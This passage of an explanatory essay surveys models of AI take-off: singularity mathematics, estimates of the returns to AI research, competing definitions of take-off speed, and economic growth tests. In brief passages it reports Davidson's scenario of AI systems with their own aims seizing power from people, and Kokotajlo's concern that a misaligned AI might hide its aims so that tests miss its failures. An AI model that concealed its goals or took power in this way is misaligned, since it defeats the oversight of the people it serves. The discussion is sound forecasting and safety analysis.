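If this integral converges (has a finite value), A becomes infinite at the date t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. He also requires f(A) to stay positive, since otherwise growth would stall before A became infinite. For kA<sup>r</sup>, the integral converges exactly when r is above 1, as before.

But if f(A) = A log A, using the natural logarithm, A never reaches infinity, even though its speed rises more than in proportion to A and its growth rate therefore keeps increasing. This is because the integral of 1/(A log A) is log(log A), which rises extremely slowly but has no upper limit, so reaching infinity would take forever. If A starts at about 2.7, it is 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and more than 500 million after three. Mathematicians call this double-exponential growth. With a slightly stronger dependence,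 f(A) = A(log A)<sup>2</sup>, and the same start, A reaches infinity after one unit of time.

Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the Singularity, did not expect one in the strict mathematical sense. Ord recounts that in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil argued that a growth rate of A log A, which gives a double exponential, was more plausible than a power of A above 1, because it avoids infinity. He could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge, and he thought long-run data already showed double-exponential growth.

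Among possible equations, A log A and its relatives occupy a very narrow band between exponential growth and a singularity. Ord suggests that A log A could arise, for example, if A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes in proportion to log A because they pick up a few ideas from one another. He concedes that a little duplicated work, or a gradual shortage of easy discoveries, would push growth out of the band.

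The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones had made the same distinction in 2017, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their Type I growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but remains finite at every moment. In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite in finite time. Fully automating the production of goods, combined with technology that improves at a steady pace, gives Type I. Fully automating research can give Type II, because new ideas then directly help to produce more ideas.

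Later authors have used "intelligence explosion" for both. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" when AI can keep speeding up its own progress without growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use "intelligence explosion" to mean a dramatic acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. That could happen without a singularity, and even without lasting acceleration. If AI made all research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, a decade of progress would take a year.

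Rising growth rates therefore do not prove that a Type II explosion has begun. In Ord's example, a measure of AI grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If this pattern continues, the measure will be about 67 times its starting value after ten months, but it will never become infinite.

### Each round takes time

A differential equation treats improvement as continuous, so that the tiniest gain immediately speeds up the next. Actual AI systems have to be designed, trained and put to work before they can help build their successors. Ord therefore replaces the smooth curve with rounds. Each has a generation time and adds some amount to A. He proves that A has a finite-time singularity if and only if two conditions hold:

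1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite period.
2. The gains add up to infinity.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds can finish before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite then. If the second fails, even infinitely many rounds leave A below some ceiling. When both hold, A passes every level before one fixed date.

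The generation time has to approach zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. If the rounds take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ years and so on, the total grows without limit, although it takes more than 12,000 rounds to reach ten years. If the nth round takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years, the total is finite, about 101 years.

Ord uses two schedules to show that larger gains cannot make up for generation times that shrink too slowly. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2<sup>A</sup>. In the second, it takes 1/n<sup>1.01</sup> years and adds only 1/n. Only the second has a singularity. But if both start at A = 1, the first passes 10<sup>600</sup> in a little over two years, while the second reaches only about 70 after half a century. The strict definition classifies growth by what happens in the limit, so it excludes the first case even though that case would be much more worrying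 to live through.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model in 1985 in which the generation times do shrink fast enough. AI systems in the model design the computers they run on, as in Yudkowsky's later example. The first doubling of speed takes 2 years, the second takes 1, the third takes ½, and so on, so infinitely many doublings are complete by the end of year 4.

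Now suppose that no round can take less than six months, because a factory needs that long to produce a new chip. The doublings take 2, 1, ½ and ½ years, so by the end of year 4 the computers are 16 times as fast as at the start. After that, speed doubles every six months, reaching about 65,000 times the original speed by year 10, but this is ordinary exponential growth. Limiting the speed of a single step removes the singularity, even with no limit on how good computers can become.

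Moravec found that the doublings are not essential either. If machines of the nth generation are n<sup>2</sup> times as fast as the first and the first round takes two years, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years. If they are only n times as fast, the total time is infinite. The dividing line between finite and infinite totals is close to this second case, and it is the same line that separates A log A from functions that grow slightly faster. According to Kendiukhov, Moravec thought the assumptions that lead to a finite-time singularity were too optimistic.

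Ord thinks there is very likely a lower limit on the generation time. Some loops are slow. A successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades to develop, and better methods for the main training of a model take months. Other loops are fast, since an AI can rewrite the software tools around itself in seconds, but such changes soon stop producing gains if the underlying model stays the same. He expects growth to be faster than exponential while the generation time shortens, then exponential at machine speed, and finally to level off.

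Ord's argument also holds if AI research consists of thousands of overlapping improvements rather than distinct generations, because a continuous model with a fixed delay between a gain and its effect on further progress cannot produce a singularity either. The delay is therefore a better indicator than the doubling time, which can fall towards zero because each round brings bigger gains, even when every round takes exactly a year. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

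### Do the returns to AI research pass the threshold?

The theory leaves open how strongly progress in AI feeds on itself. Most attempts to measure this use an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 for economic growth as a whole:

dA/dt = δL<sup>λ</sup>A<sup>1−β</sup>

Here A is the quality of the software, usually measured by how little computing power it needs for a given result. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and falls below 1 when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β is above zero because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, A has an exponent below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

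If AI systems running on a fixed stock of computers do all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run. L then rises in proportion to A, and the exponent of A becomes 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ is greater than β.

Papers use the letter r for two different quantities. In Ord's equation, as in the first one in this section, r is the whole exponent, here 1 + λ − β. In most papers that estimate the strength of the loop, r is the ratio λ/β, the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done doubles. The exponent and the ratio pass 1 together but otherwise differ. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 2. With λ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the ratio is again 2 but the exponent is only 1.1, so the singularity is much further off. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks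 Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) writes the condition as a sum instead of a fraction. Below, "returns" always means the ratio.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* borrows the names "foom" and "fizzle" for the outcomes above and below the threshold. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate the two outcomes with AI researchers who write papers. At first, one AI writes one paper a month, and it takes two papers to double the software's efficiency. The same computers can then run two AIs. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles. If each doubling needs only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many of them are complete after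 eight months. The threshold is the case where each doubling needs twice as many papers as the last.

Researchers estimate the actual returns by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. For image recognition between 2012 and 2022, Eth and Davidson cite an estimate of 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Because these figures leave out new capabilities and several other sources of progress, Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software as a whole was 1 to 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because past researchers had growing computing power for their experiments, which a loop that runs on software alone would not have.

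*The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) uses counts of published papers as a stand-in for research effort. Its central estimates of the returns to that effort are above 1 for computer vision and for language models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their data are weak. For example, the counts of language papers leave out ideas that came from research on images, and the output data are an average growth rate instead of a year-by-year record. When they measured effort by OpenAI's staff and computing power instead, they estimated returns slightly below 1.

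In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli divides the threshold into two. AI has to take over research tasks quickly enough, or the tasks left to people will limit the pace of research. It also has to become more efficient quickly enough, or a fixed stock of computers will have to cover more and more tasks. Neither can make up for the other. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22, but at only 1.07 for efficiency. The efficiency figure compares a yearly gain in AI efficiency of about 2.5-fold with growth in laboratory staff of about 2.4-fold.

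| Source | Software and measure of effort | Central estimate of returns | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Image recognition; number of researchers | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software with fixed hardware; overall judgement | none | 0.5–2 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision; published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models; published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
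| Tadepalli | Efficiency of running AI models; laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1. When Tadepalli ran simulations that drew each input from the range of published evidence, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency gains accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs combined.

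The need for experiments could matter more than any of these figures. Suppose computing power makes up two thirds of the input to research and labour one third. If computing power is fixed, extra AI researchers then contribute only a third as much as the returns suggest. This puts all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1, with language models at about 0.63. Whitfill and Wu's condition is even stricter if labour is a poor substitute for computing power. A software explosion would then require ideas to build on one another so strongly that a fixed number of human researchers could also set one off, and there is little sign of that in the history of research. Eth and Davidson argue, however, that more efficient software reduces the computing power that experiments need, and that AI researchers could learn more from small experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out computing power for experiments,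 so his 49% cannot settle this dispute.

Chan and colleagues calculate that returns between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation would make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if the optimistic estimates are right and nothing else gets in the way. A year's worth of today's progress would then take about five weeks.

The loop does not seem to be that strong yet. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score combining many benchmarks. They calculate that for acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point must raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. Judging by engineers' own reports of how much AI helps them, the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising. This is compatible with Tadepalli's result, which concerns where present trends would lead in the long run, because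 Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop while people still do much of the work.

In Ord's integral, whether A reaches infinity depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, but all these estimates cover only a short range. Returns above 1 today are some evidence for an explosion, but they could fall below 1 at the next level of ability. Returns that start below 1 could also rise above it. Cunningham and colleagues similarly expect temporary "growth spurts", because AI may speed up one part of model-building until the parts it cannot help with hold back the rest.

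### A model that is meant to fail

One objection to the strict definition is that nothing in a finite universe becomes infinite. Ord replies that he is not sure anyone in the field expects it to. Researchers who use these equations expect them to hold for a limited period and then fail, just as an exponential describes bacteria in a dish only until food runs short. Kendiukhov adds that the date at which an equation reaches infinity can indicate a change in how the system behaves. World population followed such a curve until about 1970, and in 1960 Heinz von Foerster extrapolated it to forecast that population would become infinite in 2026.

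Some measures, however, can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. If an AI system becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, the average time between its mistakes becomes infinite, while its success rate only rises to 100%. Ord thinks the same could happen to a popular measure of AI progress from the research group METR, the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time. Hutter's chess program, with its two scales, is a similar example. Switching from a quantity to its logarithm can never create or remove a singularity, but switching to a measure with a maximum can. So Kendiukhov's strong singularity passes every threshold only on the scale he chose. A system with an infinite score at routine computer work might still fall short of people at other tasks.

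For most measures, then, how useful the date is depends on how long the model has to hold. If the returns are well above 1, it need not hold for long. For example, if the returns are 2 and AI researchers do not duplicate one another's work, the software is 100 times as efficient as at the start once 90% of the time to the singularity has passed. The model might well hold over that range, and the date would then be a fair guide to when growth would be most dramatic.

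With returns of 1.07, Tadepalli's central estimate for efficiency, the software would have to become about two thousand trillion times as efficient to reach the same point. Growth would almost certainly hit some limit long before then. The equation still gives a definite date, but there would be no reason to expect anything special to happen on it.

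## Take-off measured by the clock

People who ask whether take-off will be hard or soft often want to know how long it will last. This is separate from whether growth becomes infinite, because a growth equation can reach infinity next year or in ten thousand years, and a take-off could be over in a week without anything becoming infinite. The length of a take-off depends as much on which points count as its start and end as on how fast AI improves.

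### Vinge's hard and soft take-offs

On 16 September 1998 the economist Robin Hanson forwarded a message from Vinge to a mailing list. For planning purposes, Vinge divided the future into three cases: the Singularity does not happen (or nobody can recognise it), there is a hard take-off, or there is a soft one. He did not define "hard" or "soft" and seems to have expected his readers to know the terms, so they may well be older than his message.

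Vinge did link hard and soft take-offs to different causes. He thought AI had a high chance of producing a hard take-off, while amplifying human intelligence might proceed slowly and then become explosive. The gentlest route was "Metaman", the writer Gregory Stock's name for a single intelligent being that people and their networks might come to form. Vinge recalled that an audience member at a 1982 AI conference thought this version had happened centuries ago. A take-off can evidently be so soft that people disagree over whether it has already happened. Vinge wrote that if he had to bet, he would rank a very hard take-off first, arising from great numbers of small networked processors. He ranked no Singularity second, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their software.

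In his 2005 talk, Vinge gave durations for soft and hard take-offs. A soft take-off lasts years, and people may still argue about exactly when it began and ended. A hard take-off lasts a very short time, perhaps less than 100 hours, and has no obvious precursors.

These definitions leave a wide gap: a six-month transition fits neither. They also combine how long a transition takes with how much warning precedes it. A four-day transition after ten years of clear signs would be short enough to count as hard, but it would have had precursors. If people cannot agree on when a soft take-off began and ended, they cannot agree on exactly how long it took.

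### Bostrom's three speeds

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom measures take-off from when a system reaches roughly human level to when it becomes strongly superintelligent, which means vastly more intelligent than all of present-day humanity combined. A fast take-off lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. The wiki of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, instead defines a hard take-off as one that takes minutes, days or months, and a soft take-off as one that takes years or decades.

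| Length of the transition | Vinge, 2005 | Bostrom, 2014 | LessWrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Hard, if it has no obvious precursors | Fast | Hard |
| 3 weeks | Neither | Between fast and moderate | Hard |
| 6 months | Neither | Moderate | Hard |
| 3 years | Soft | Moderate | Soft |
| 30 years | Soft | Slow | Soft |

According to *Superintelligence 6*, a set of notes for an online reading group, Bostrom concluded that a fast or moderate take-off was likely and a slow one possible. The likely range therefore runs from a few minutes to several years, and most of it is too slow to count as a hard take-off in Vinge's sense.

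His reasoning rests on a simple relation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, so it is high when a small gain takes a lot of effort. If both double, the system improves at the same speed as before.

The relation gives the speed of improvement, so to work out how long a take-off lasts we also need to know how much the AI has to improve. Suppose that an AI does all the work of improving itself, so that optimisation power rises in proportion to its intelligence. Its intelligence starts at 1 on an invented scale and at first rises at a rate of one unit a year. The table shows how long it takes to reach two possible thresholds for superintelligence, 8 and 64.

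| What happens to recalcitrance | From 1 to 8 | From 1 to 64 |
|---|---|---|
| It rises in proportion to intelligence | 7 years | 63 years |
| It stays the same | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| It halves whenever intelligence doubles | 10.5 months | 11.8 months |

The exact definition of superintelligence matters most to people who expect a slow take-off. If recalcitrance rises, the choice of threshold can determine whether a take-off counts as moderate or slow. The choice hardly matters if recalcitrance falls fast enough, because the system then passes both thresholds within six weeks of each other.

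Bostrom expected optimisation power to grow. A promising project would attract money and researchers, and later reach a "crossover", when much of the effort comes from the AI itself and recursive self-improvement begins. But optimisation power could stall, for example if investors lost interest, governments imposed limits, or researchers had to wait for experiments to finish.

He thought recalcitrance would probably fall, partly because digital minds are easy to copy, edit and enlarge. There might also be "overhangs", such as spare computing power that better software could use at once, or a vast store of text that a system could absorb as soon as it learned to read well. He also suggested that one missing insight might hold up AI for so long that discovering it would take a system from below human level to far above. But researchers may find the easy improvements first, which would make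 recalcitrance rise.

One reader who replied to *Superintelligence 6* found the case for low recalcitrance weak. The reader argued that developers had probably used up the overhangs already, and that fast-improving hardware helps every kind of software, not only AI. The whole argument then depends on an enormous rise in optimisation power. The reader also pointed out that an overhang is a one-off. This seems right, since spare computers can speed up a project once but do not make each later improvement easier than the last.

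The relation cannot settle the dispute because it is true by definition, as *Superintelligence 6* points out. Bostrom also gave no unit for intelligence, so nobody can measure recalcitrance and calculate a date. The relation is useful for sorting arguments, since anyone who expects a short take-off has to explain why effort will grow faster than difficulty.

### From a fifth of all tasks to all of them

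In a 2023 draft report on take-off speeds for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson starts the clock much earlier, when AI could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2022. He stops it when AI could readily do all of them as well as a human professional, so his take-off ends roughly where Bostrom's begins. He separately guesses that getting from there to superintelligence would take less than a year unless people chose to go slower.

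He gave these probabilities in 2023, on the assumption that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would arrive by 2100:

| Time from 20% to 100% | Tasks across the economy | Tasks in AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 3 months | about 10% | not given |
| Less than 1 year | about 25% | about 10% |
| Less than 3 years | about 50% | about 30% |
| Less than 10 years | about 80% | about 70% |

The two columns describe the same expected future. Davidson thought AI would learn to do AI research sooner than most other work. By the time it could do a fifth of the economy's tasks, it would be doing more than a fifth of AI research and speeding up its own progress. Measuring from the point where AI can do a fifth of research tasks includes an earlier period in which AI helps less, so the take-off looks slower.

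To estimate the length, Davidson again used a distance and a speed, both measured in "effective compute", the computing power that goes into training an AI, adjusted for better algorithms. His best guess was that AI able to do all tasks would need 10,000 times as much as AI able to do a fifth of them. He expected effective compute to grow by a factor of more than five a year, and possibly by a factor of 100. Crossing the gap takes 5.7 years at fivefold growth and two years at hundredfold growth. He assumed no sudden jumps in either case.

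The size of the gap is more doubtful. Human brains have only about three times as many connections as chimpanzee brains, which suggests that a modest increase in scale might take AI from doing a few tasks to doing nearly all of them. Automating 20% of a job is also hard when all its parts depend on one another, so AI that can do 20% of the work might arrive only shortly before AI that can do all of it. But machines may be much better suited to some tasks than to others. Davidson suggested that people have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most people worked on the land, with machines far less intelligent than humans. If AI takes over today's tasks in the same way, it could pass 20% decades before it reaches 100%.

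All these figures concern what AI could do. Davidson distinguished this "capabilities take-off" from an "impact take-off", in which AI changes the world. If AI systems reliably did what people wanted, he expected the capabilities take-off to last about three years, but he thought companies would need about ten years to go from using AI for 20% of tasks to using it for more than 95%, because of ordinary delays, caution and opposition from workers. If the systems had aims of their own, the impact could instead arrive very suddenly, when they realised that they could take power from people. Employment figures depend on how much people use AI, so they would not show when the capabilities take-off had started.

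Davidson's probabilities are also dated. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) notes that computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than his model assumed. With his settings, his model predicted AI able to do all cognitive tasks in 2040, but with newer data it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s. Davidson calculated that if training such an AI took a hundred-thousandth of the computing power he had assumed, the chance of a take-off lasting under a year would rise from about 25% to about 40%.

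### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 in which AI reaches superintelligence within that year. For the forecast that accompanied it, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, started the clock inside an AI company. They used four milestones:

1. A superhuman coder does the programming for AI research at least as well as the company's best programmer. With 5% of its computing power, the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, and each copy finishes tasks 30 times as fast.
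2. A superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
3. A superintelligent AI researcher is ahead of the company's best researcher by twice the gap between that person and the median researcher there.
4. An artificial superintelligence is ahead of the best human professional by twice the gap between the best and the median, in every cognitive task.

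For each stage, they estimated how long human researchers would need on their own and how much AI would speed up the work. They assumed that the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and that training runs used no additional computing power.

| Stage ends with | Time for humans alone | Speed-up during the stage | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no time at all | 5 to 25 times | July 2027 |
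| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 times | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The central estimates add up to 118 years of human research, which AI does in about one year. Coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but the first speed-up in research is only fivefold because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for the results.

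The median of about a year is very uncertain. The 80% range for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so the take-off could last anywhere from three months to more than seventy years. For the last stage, the range for the time human researchers alone would need was 2.4 years to a million years. Kokotajlo and Lifland later added that the forecast relied substantially on intuition, because there was too little evidence to do otherwise.

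In December 2025 the group began measuring take-off from a lower milestone, the "Automated Coder". AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Lifland gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow within a year and a 60% chance within three years.

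The group's new model also gave a slower take-off than the old one. The new model depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In the 2025 forecast, each doubling of the speed of AI research took about 30% less time than the last. In the middle case of the new model, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last if only research taste improved. Even so, 38% of the simulated take-offs were at least as fast as the old median. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) explains that Lifland thought the model's take-off was too slow because the model left out the automation of chip development and of the wider economy.

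The revision of April 2026 mainly moved the start of take-off earlier. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The latest revision, which AI Futures Project published on 16 August 2026, also changed the length of take-off. The model now includes the time a company needs to train a new AI before it benefits from better methods. This delay is part of what Ord calls the generation time, and including it made take-off somewhat slower and very fast take-offs less common. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, gave a 25% chance that unforeseen steps that must happen one after another would stretch even the fastest take-offs to at least six months, measured from the Automated Coder to AI that matches the top experts in virtually every field.

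The August revision also offers a better sign that the take-off has begun. Earlier versions extrapolated METR's measure of task length. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) objected that changing one assumption about that trend could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The group now gives most weight to how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo puts this at about twofold today and expects about twentyfold at the Automated Coder milestone. If the gain over unaided work doubles every five months, as he estimates, reaching twentyfold would take about 21 months. The present figure is uncertain, since the evidence he considered runs from 1.04-fold in a METR study, which he treats as a lower bound, to fourfold in a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate it.

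Subtracting one median forecast date from another can also give a misleading length for a take-off. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview from before the April revision, Lifland gave median dates of 2032 for the Automated Coder and 2035 for AI that outdoes top experts, but his median for the time between them was only about 1.25 years. To see how this can happen, suppose the first milestone is equally likely to come in 2, 4 or 6 years. Whenever it comes, there is a two-thirds chance that the second follows 1 year later and a one-third chance that it follows 10 years later. The median for the first is then 4 years from now and the median for the second is 7, a difference of three years, but the median gap is one year. Lifland's median for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, with a one-in-five chance of more than about ten.

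### One trajectory with several lengths

All these clocks can run on the same future. The following trajectory is invented:

- In year 0, AI could do 20% of cognitive tasks.
- In year 2, an AI company would rather lose its software engineers than its AI.
- In year 3, AI could do every cognitive task as well as a human professional.
- In year 3.5, AI is superintelligent.

| Whose definition | Clock starts | Clock stops | Length of take-off |
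|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Year 0 | Year 3 | 3 years |
| AI Futures Project | Year 2 | Year 3.5 | 18 months |
| Bostrom | Year 3 | Year 3.5 | 6 months |

Someone who predicts a three-year take-off and someone who predicts a six-month one may therefore agree about everything that will happen. Two forecasters who both predict a one-year take-off may also expect different futures, if one uses Davidson's definition and the other uses Bostrom's. The first might think that AI will go from doing a fifth of tasks to doing all of them in a year, and then take twenty years to become superintelligent. The second might expect thirty years of gradual automation and then one year from human level to superintelligence.

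The six-month figure for Bostrom's definition also depends on what "superintelligent" means. The table assumes that the system at year 3.5 meets everyone's standard for superintelligence. If it were far ahead of every individual expert but needed another twenty years to surpass all of humanity combined, the take-off would be slow by Bostrom's definition but would still have lasted 18 months by the AI Futures Project's.

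"Take-off" can even refer to a single moment. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo recorded in July, summarise his median date for take-off as the end of 2028. They use the word to mean the moment when AI fully automates AI research. In the invented trajectory, this would fall somewhere between year 2 and year 3, and we could not tell from the date alone how long anything took.

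### Why the length matters

Bostrom's classes differ in what people could do during the take-off. During a slow take-off, governments could pass laws, and developers could test each slightly more capable system before building the next. During a take-off of a few hours, people would have to rely on precautions they had already taken.

Vinge feared a hard take-off for much the same reason. He compared its onset to an avalanche or an earthquake and thought it might be impossible to plan for rationally. He thought it could begin as a side effect of an innocent experiment, or at the height of an arms race. He considered bans on research futile and hoped that amplified human intelligence would help researchers keep up as the runaway approached, though he admitted that this might not slow the transition at all. He valued a soft take-off because people could keep some control, and the length of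 a take-off is only a rough guide to how much control they would have.

In the interview with Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo argues that safety research would take more than a few months, and probably more than a year. Engineers usually make things safe by watching them fail and fixing the fault. But a capable AI with the wrong aims might hide them until nobody could stop it, so the most important failures would not show up in tests. Developers might have to halt several times and repeat long training runs with a different design. Safety measures could also add time, just as seat belts and airbags add to the cost of a car. If only humans did the research, he thinks even a decade might be too short.

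AI could do some of that research itself. AI systems that think 100 times as fast as people could fit fifty years of thought into a six-month take-off. Kokotajlo finds it plausible that a billion of them could solve the problem in a few years. But developers would already have to trust these systems, which is part of what the research is meant to achieve, and experiments would still take time to run. Governments would gain less because, as Kokotajlo points out, people would still think at their usual speed, although AI advisers could help them adapt faster. As in Hutter's simulated society, the length of a take-off therefore depends on whose clock one uses, and six months could be a long time for safety research but a very short time for a parliament.

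The time available also depends on when people notice. In the invented trajectory, a government that recognised the signs in year 0 would have three and a half years before superintelligence, while one that waited for proof of human-level AI would have six months. Davidson's early starting point has an advantage over Bostrom's here because it covers the years in which a warning could still be useful.

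The length of the take-off is also partly a choice. In July 2026 Kokotajlo's group published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI down under an agreement that each could verify. Under the plan, AI would reach the level of top experts in the mid-2030s and stay there for several years, and superintelligence would come in 2040. Even with this deliberate slowdown, the take-off would last about five years, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale. The group puts the chance of something like this slowdown at between 5% and 20%. Its August forecasts exclude that possibility because they assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, so they would not be proved wrong if governments stretched the take-off to five years.

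## Take-off measured by economic growth

Bostrom, Davidson and the AI Futures Project time take-off by what AI can do, which has no agreed scale. Some economists and AI researchers instead use output, the total value of the goods and services an economy produces in a year. Governments publish this figure, usually as gross domestic product (GDP), and the sum over all countries is world output. By this measure, a take-off is a large rise in the rate of economic growth, whatever happens to machine intelligence.

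### Hanson's growth modes

In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson calls a singularity "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", with very rapid and uneven change afterwards. By this standard, at least two have already happened: the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. Each began a new growth mode, a long era in which the economy doubled at roughly regular intervals. For the foraging era, Hanson measures growth by population instead of output.

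| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode | Doublings by 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | About 250,000 years | – | 9 |
| Farming | About 900 years | About 250 times | 7 |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 60 times | 10 so far |

Hanson uses "singularity" to mean a switch from one mode of exponential growth to a faster one. The switch to farming took a few thousand years and the switch to industry took a few centuries, in each case less than one doubling time of the old mode. If the next switch followed the pattern, it would take less than 15 years, the current doubling time.

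Hanson expected the next growth mode to be 60 to 250 times as fast as the present one, with output doubling every week to every month. At one doubling a month, the economy would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. His arithmetic is slightly off, because dividing the present doubling time of 15 years by 60 gives three months, and dividing it by 250 gives about three weeks. His shorter times fit better with an estimate from an earlier paper.

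In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. Two models matched the data about equally well. The first added up four exponentials, one of which doubled every 58 years and had no obvious meaning. The second, which he preferred, had three modes (foraging, farming and industry) and let each one either replace its predecessor or work alongside it. Farming largely replaced foraging because both needed the same land, so that transition was sharp. Industry and farming complemented each other, so the Industrial Revolution was gradual. In this model it was still under way in 2000, and industrial growth by itself would double output every 6.3 years.

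The preferred model therefore predicted that, even without a new mode, growth would be nearly 6% a year in 2020 and still rising. The industrial mode would draw level with the old one that year, making the growth rate the average of the two modes' rates. But in a 2021 written debate with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put world growth at 3–4% a year and said it had been in that range since 2010. This counts against the 6.3-year figure and so against the shortest forecasts for the next mode.

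Hanson's forecasts varied a good deal. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a mailing-list message, put the next doubling time between one month and four years. His preferred model later gave 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and in the abstract of a further version he wrote of "days, not years". The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks looks precise only because it comes from three past speed-ups of similar size, including the one from the growth of animal brains to the growth of the human population.

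The date of the next switch is even less certain. If each mode lasts for about the same number of doublings, the industrial mode should already have ended. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of animal brains did before humans appeared, it will end around 2075. Hanson also checked what his models would have forecast from data up to 1900. The first model predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model predicted 22-fold, because it placed the industrial switch 40 years too late. He concluded that these methods estimate growth rates better than dates.

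The data for the remote past are also thin. Scholars have some ancient censuses from China and Rome, as Open Philanthropy notes, but for most of prehistory they estimate population from indirect evidence. The economist Brad De Long estimated output from such figures by assuming that people lived near subsistence. For the time before 10,000 BC, Hanson used two population figures, based partly on genetic studies, which are too few to show whether the foraging mode grew steadily, as he assumes.

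Hanson argues for AI as the cause of the next switch on grounds separate from these curves. An innovation in one industry cannot transform growth, because each industry is a small part of the economy. But about two thirds of income in rich countries goes to wages, so machines that could replace human labour would affect nearly everything. Companies can build machines much faster than families can raise and educate workers. The cost of computing has also fallen faster than the economy has grown, and a larger computer industry would probably improve computers faster still.

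A take-off measured by economic growth only requires machines to do most mental tasks as well as people do. Hanson (2000), in *Singulatarian in Spite of Myself?*, said that his paper "basically" predicted a singularity within a century, but his singularity does not require superintelligence. Vinge's event could also happen without Hanson's, if a superhuman mind appeared but had little effect on what factories and offices produced.

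### Christiano's doubling test

Hanson's definition leaves mostly open how a switch would unfold. On 24 February 2018 Christiano proposed a test of take-off speed, which Kokotajlo quotes in a study for AI Impacts. By this test, take-off is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano added that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. He expected a slow take-off because he thought weaker AI would transform the economy before very powerful AI arrived.

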